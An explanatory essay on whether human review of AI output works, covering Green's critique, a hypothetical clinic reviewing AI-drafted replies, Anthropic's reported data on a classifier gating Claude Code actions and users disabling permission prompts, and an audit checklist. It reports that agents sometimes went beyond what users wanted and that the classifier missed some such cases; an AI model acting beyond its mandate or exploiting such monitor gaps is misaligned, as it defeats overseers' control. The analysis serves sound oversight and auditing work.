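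Ben Green makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are generally unable to do what oversight policies ask of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it couldn't otherwise defend, because an official will make the final decision. Green would require the institution to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a democratic body approves it.

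This could happen at the clinic, where about 9.4% of replies are still faulty after review. A hospital board that would otherwise reject a tool with that error rate might approve it because a doctor reviews each draft. If a reply then harms a patient, the doctor named beside it in the log has to explain it.

Green's conclusion depends on how badly people perform, which varies. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, while crowdworkers caught most wrong digits. His argument is strongest where errors are rare, subtle and scattered among many routine approvals, and much weaker where a trained person compares a short text with a reliable source. A workplace can plant errors to find out which case it resembles, so it is reasonable to ask for that evidence before relying on review, as Green proposes, without assuming that review always fails.

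### Fewer decisions for people

Another response is to let software handle routine cases and save people's attention for the few that matter. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had already turned off permission prompts at some point, either entirely or for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. This matters to an auditor because a log of approvals leaves out everything the agent did without a prompt.

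In auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, actions such as reading files or editing code within the project run without a check. A classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway it toward approval. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program prompts the user.

In an early test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

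The later study with paid testers suggests that inattentive approval adds almost nothing to such a check. The testers refused only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier had let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

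Whether a clinic would gain from the same approach depends on how well its doctors review drafts now. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and an automated checker flags 80 of those along with 45 sound ones. Doctors review only the 125 flagged drafts, and the rest go out unread. If they have more time for each draft and catch 70% of the faulty ones they see, they stop 56. Doctors who skim all 1,000 drafts and catch 20% of the faulty ones stop only 20, so the checker would be a large improvement for them. But careful doctors who catch 90% without the checker stop 90, and with it they could stop at most 80.

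The clinic would have to test whether the hoped-for 70% is right. It seems plausible because nearly two thirds of the flagged drafts are faulty, which gives doctors a reason to look closely. But doctors might come to trust the checker and look only for the kinds of error it usually flags.

The change would also make the old log useless for comparison. Doctors who used to correct a few percent of all drafts might now correct half of the ones they see, with no change in the model. The auditor would need to sample the 875 drafts that no doctor read, because any faults in them are ones the checker missed, and no doctor's decision will ever record them.

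### An audit checklist

An auditor who wants to know whether review works can ask for five kinds of evidence:

| What to check | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate by reviewer and session length | Results on planted errors, with the time since the session began | Few catches, or a fall late in the session |
| Time per decision | Length of each message and draft, and how long the reviewer had them open | Many approvals faster than anyone can read |
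| Corrections on planted errors | The text that the reviewer tried to send | Edits that leave the error in place |
| Blind-audit disagreement | Experts' judgments of a random sample, including accepted drafts | Many accepted drafts that experts call faulty |
| What reviewers lose by refusing | Time needed to refuse, performance targets, what followed earlier refusals | Refusing costs far more than accepting |

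The auditor should choose the random sample and approve the planted errors. A hospital that chooses its own errors could plant misspelled drug names, which doctors may catch easily, even if the model's usual fault is overlooking kidney disease.

No single detection rate is good enough everywhere, because the harm also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the hospital decides beforehand that at most a share *L* of all drafts may go out with a fault, reviewers have to remove at least

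1 − *L* / *e*

of the faults. With a limit of 1%, they must remove 80% if the fault rate is 5%, but only half if it is 2%. What counts here is the share of faults they actually remove, which is lower than *s* if some edits miss the point. The auditor also needs the needless-edit rate, to rule out reviewers who simply edit everything.

The hospital would need a little over 100 planted errors from the start of sessions, and as many from the end, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one among Anthropic's testers. Finding no difference in a smaller audit wouldn't show that doctors stay alert.

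Reading time is easier to check. At a brisk four words a second, a 160-word draft takes 40 seconds to read. A doctor who sends it after 10 seconds can have read only about a quarter of it at that speed, and less if those seconds also included reading the patient's message. A long time doesn't prove that the doctor read the draft, so this check can only provide evidence against the review. The auditor should add up every period in which the doctor had the draft open, because the doctor may read it in the morning and send it in the afternoon.

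When an expert and a doctor disagree about a draft, the auditor should have a second expert judge it independently. In the clinic's blind audit, experts called 30 of 382 accepted drafts (7.9%) faulty. If a second expert agrees on 27 of those 30, the doctors have a serious problem with accepting faulty drafts, but if the second expert agrees on only 10, the clinic first needs a clearer definition of a fault.

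The extra work of rejecting a draft often gets the least attention, although it can undermine all the other safeguards. Suppose a doctor takes 30 seconds to approve a draft and four minutes to write a reply from scratch. If 12 of the doctor's 60 messages have drafts that should be rejected, rejecting them all would add 42 minutes of work. Even a little extra work can matter, as it did for the crowdworkers who had to type in the right figure.

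The timings don't capture all the pressure on doctors to approve drafts. A manager may treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of efficiency, or a department may have lost staff because the tool was supposed to save time. The auditor can pick twenty past refusals and ask the doctors what happened after each one. If every refusal led to a request for an explanation and approvals never did, the doctors are less free to refuse than the hospital promises in its policy.
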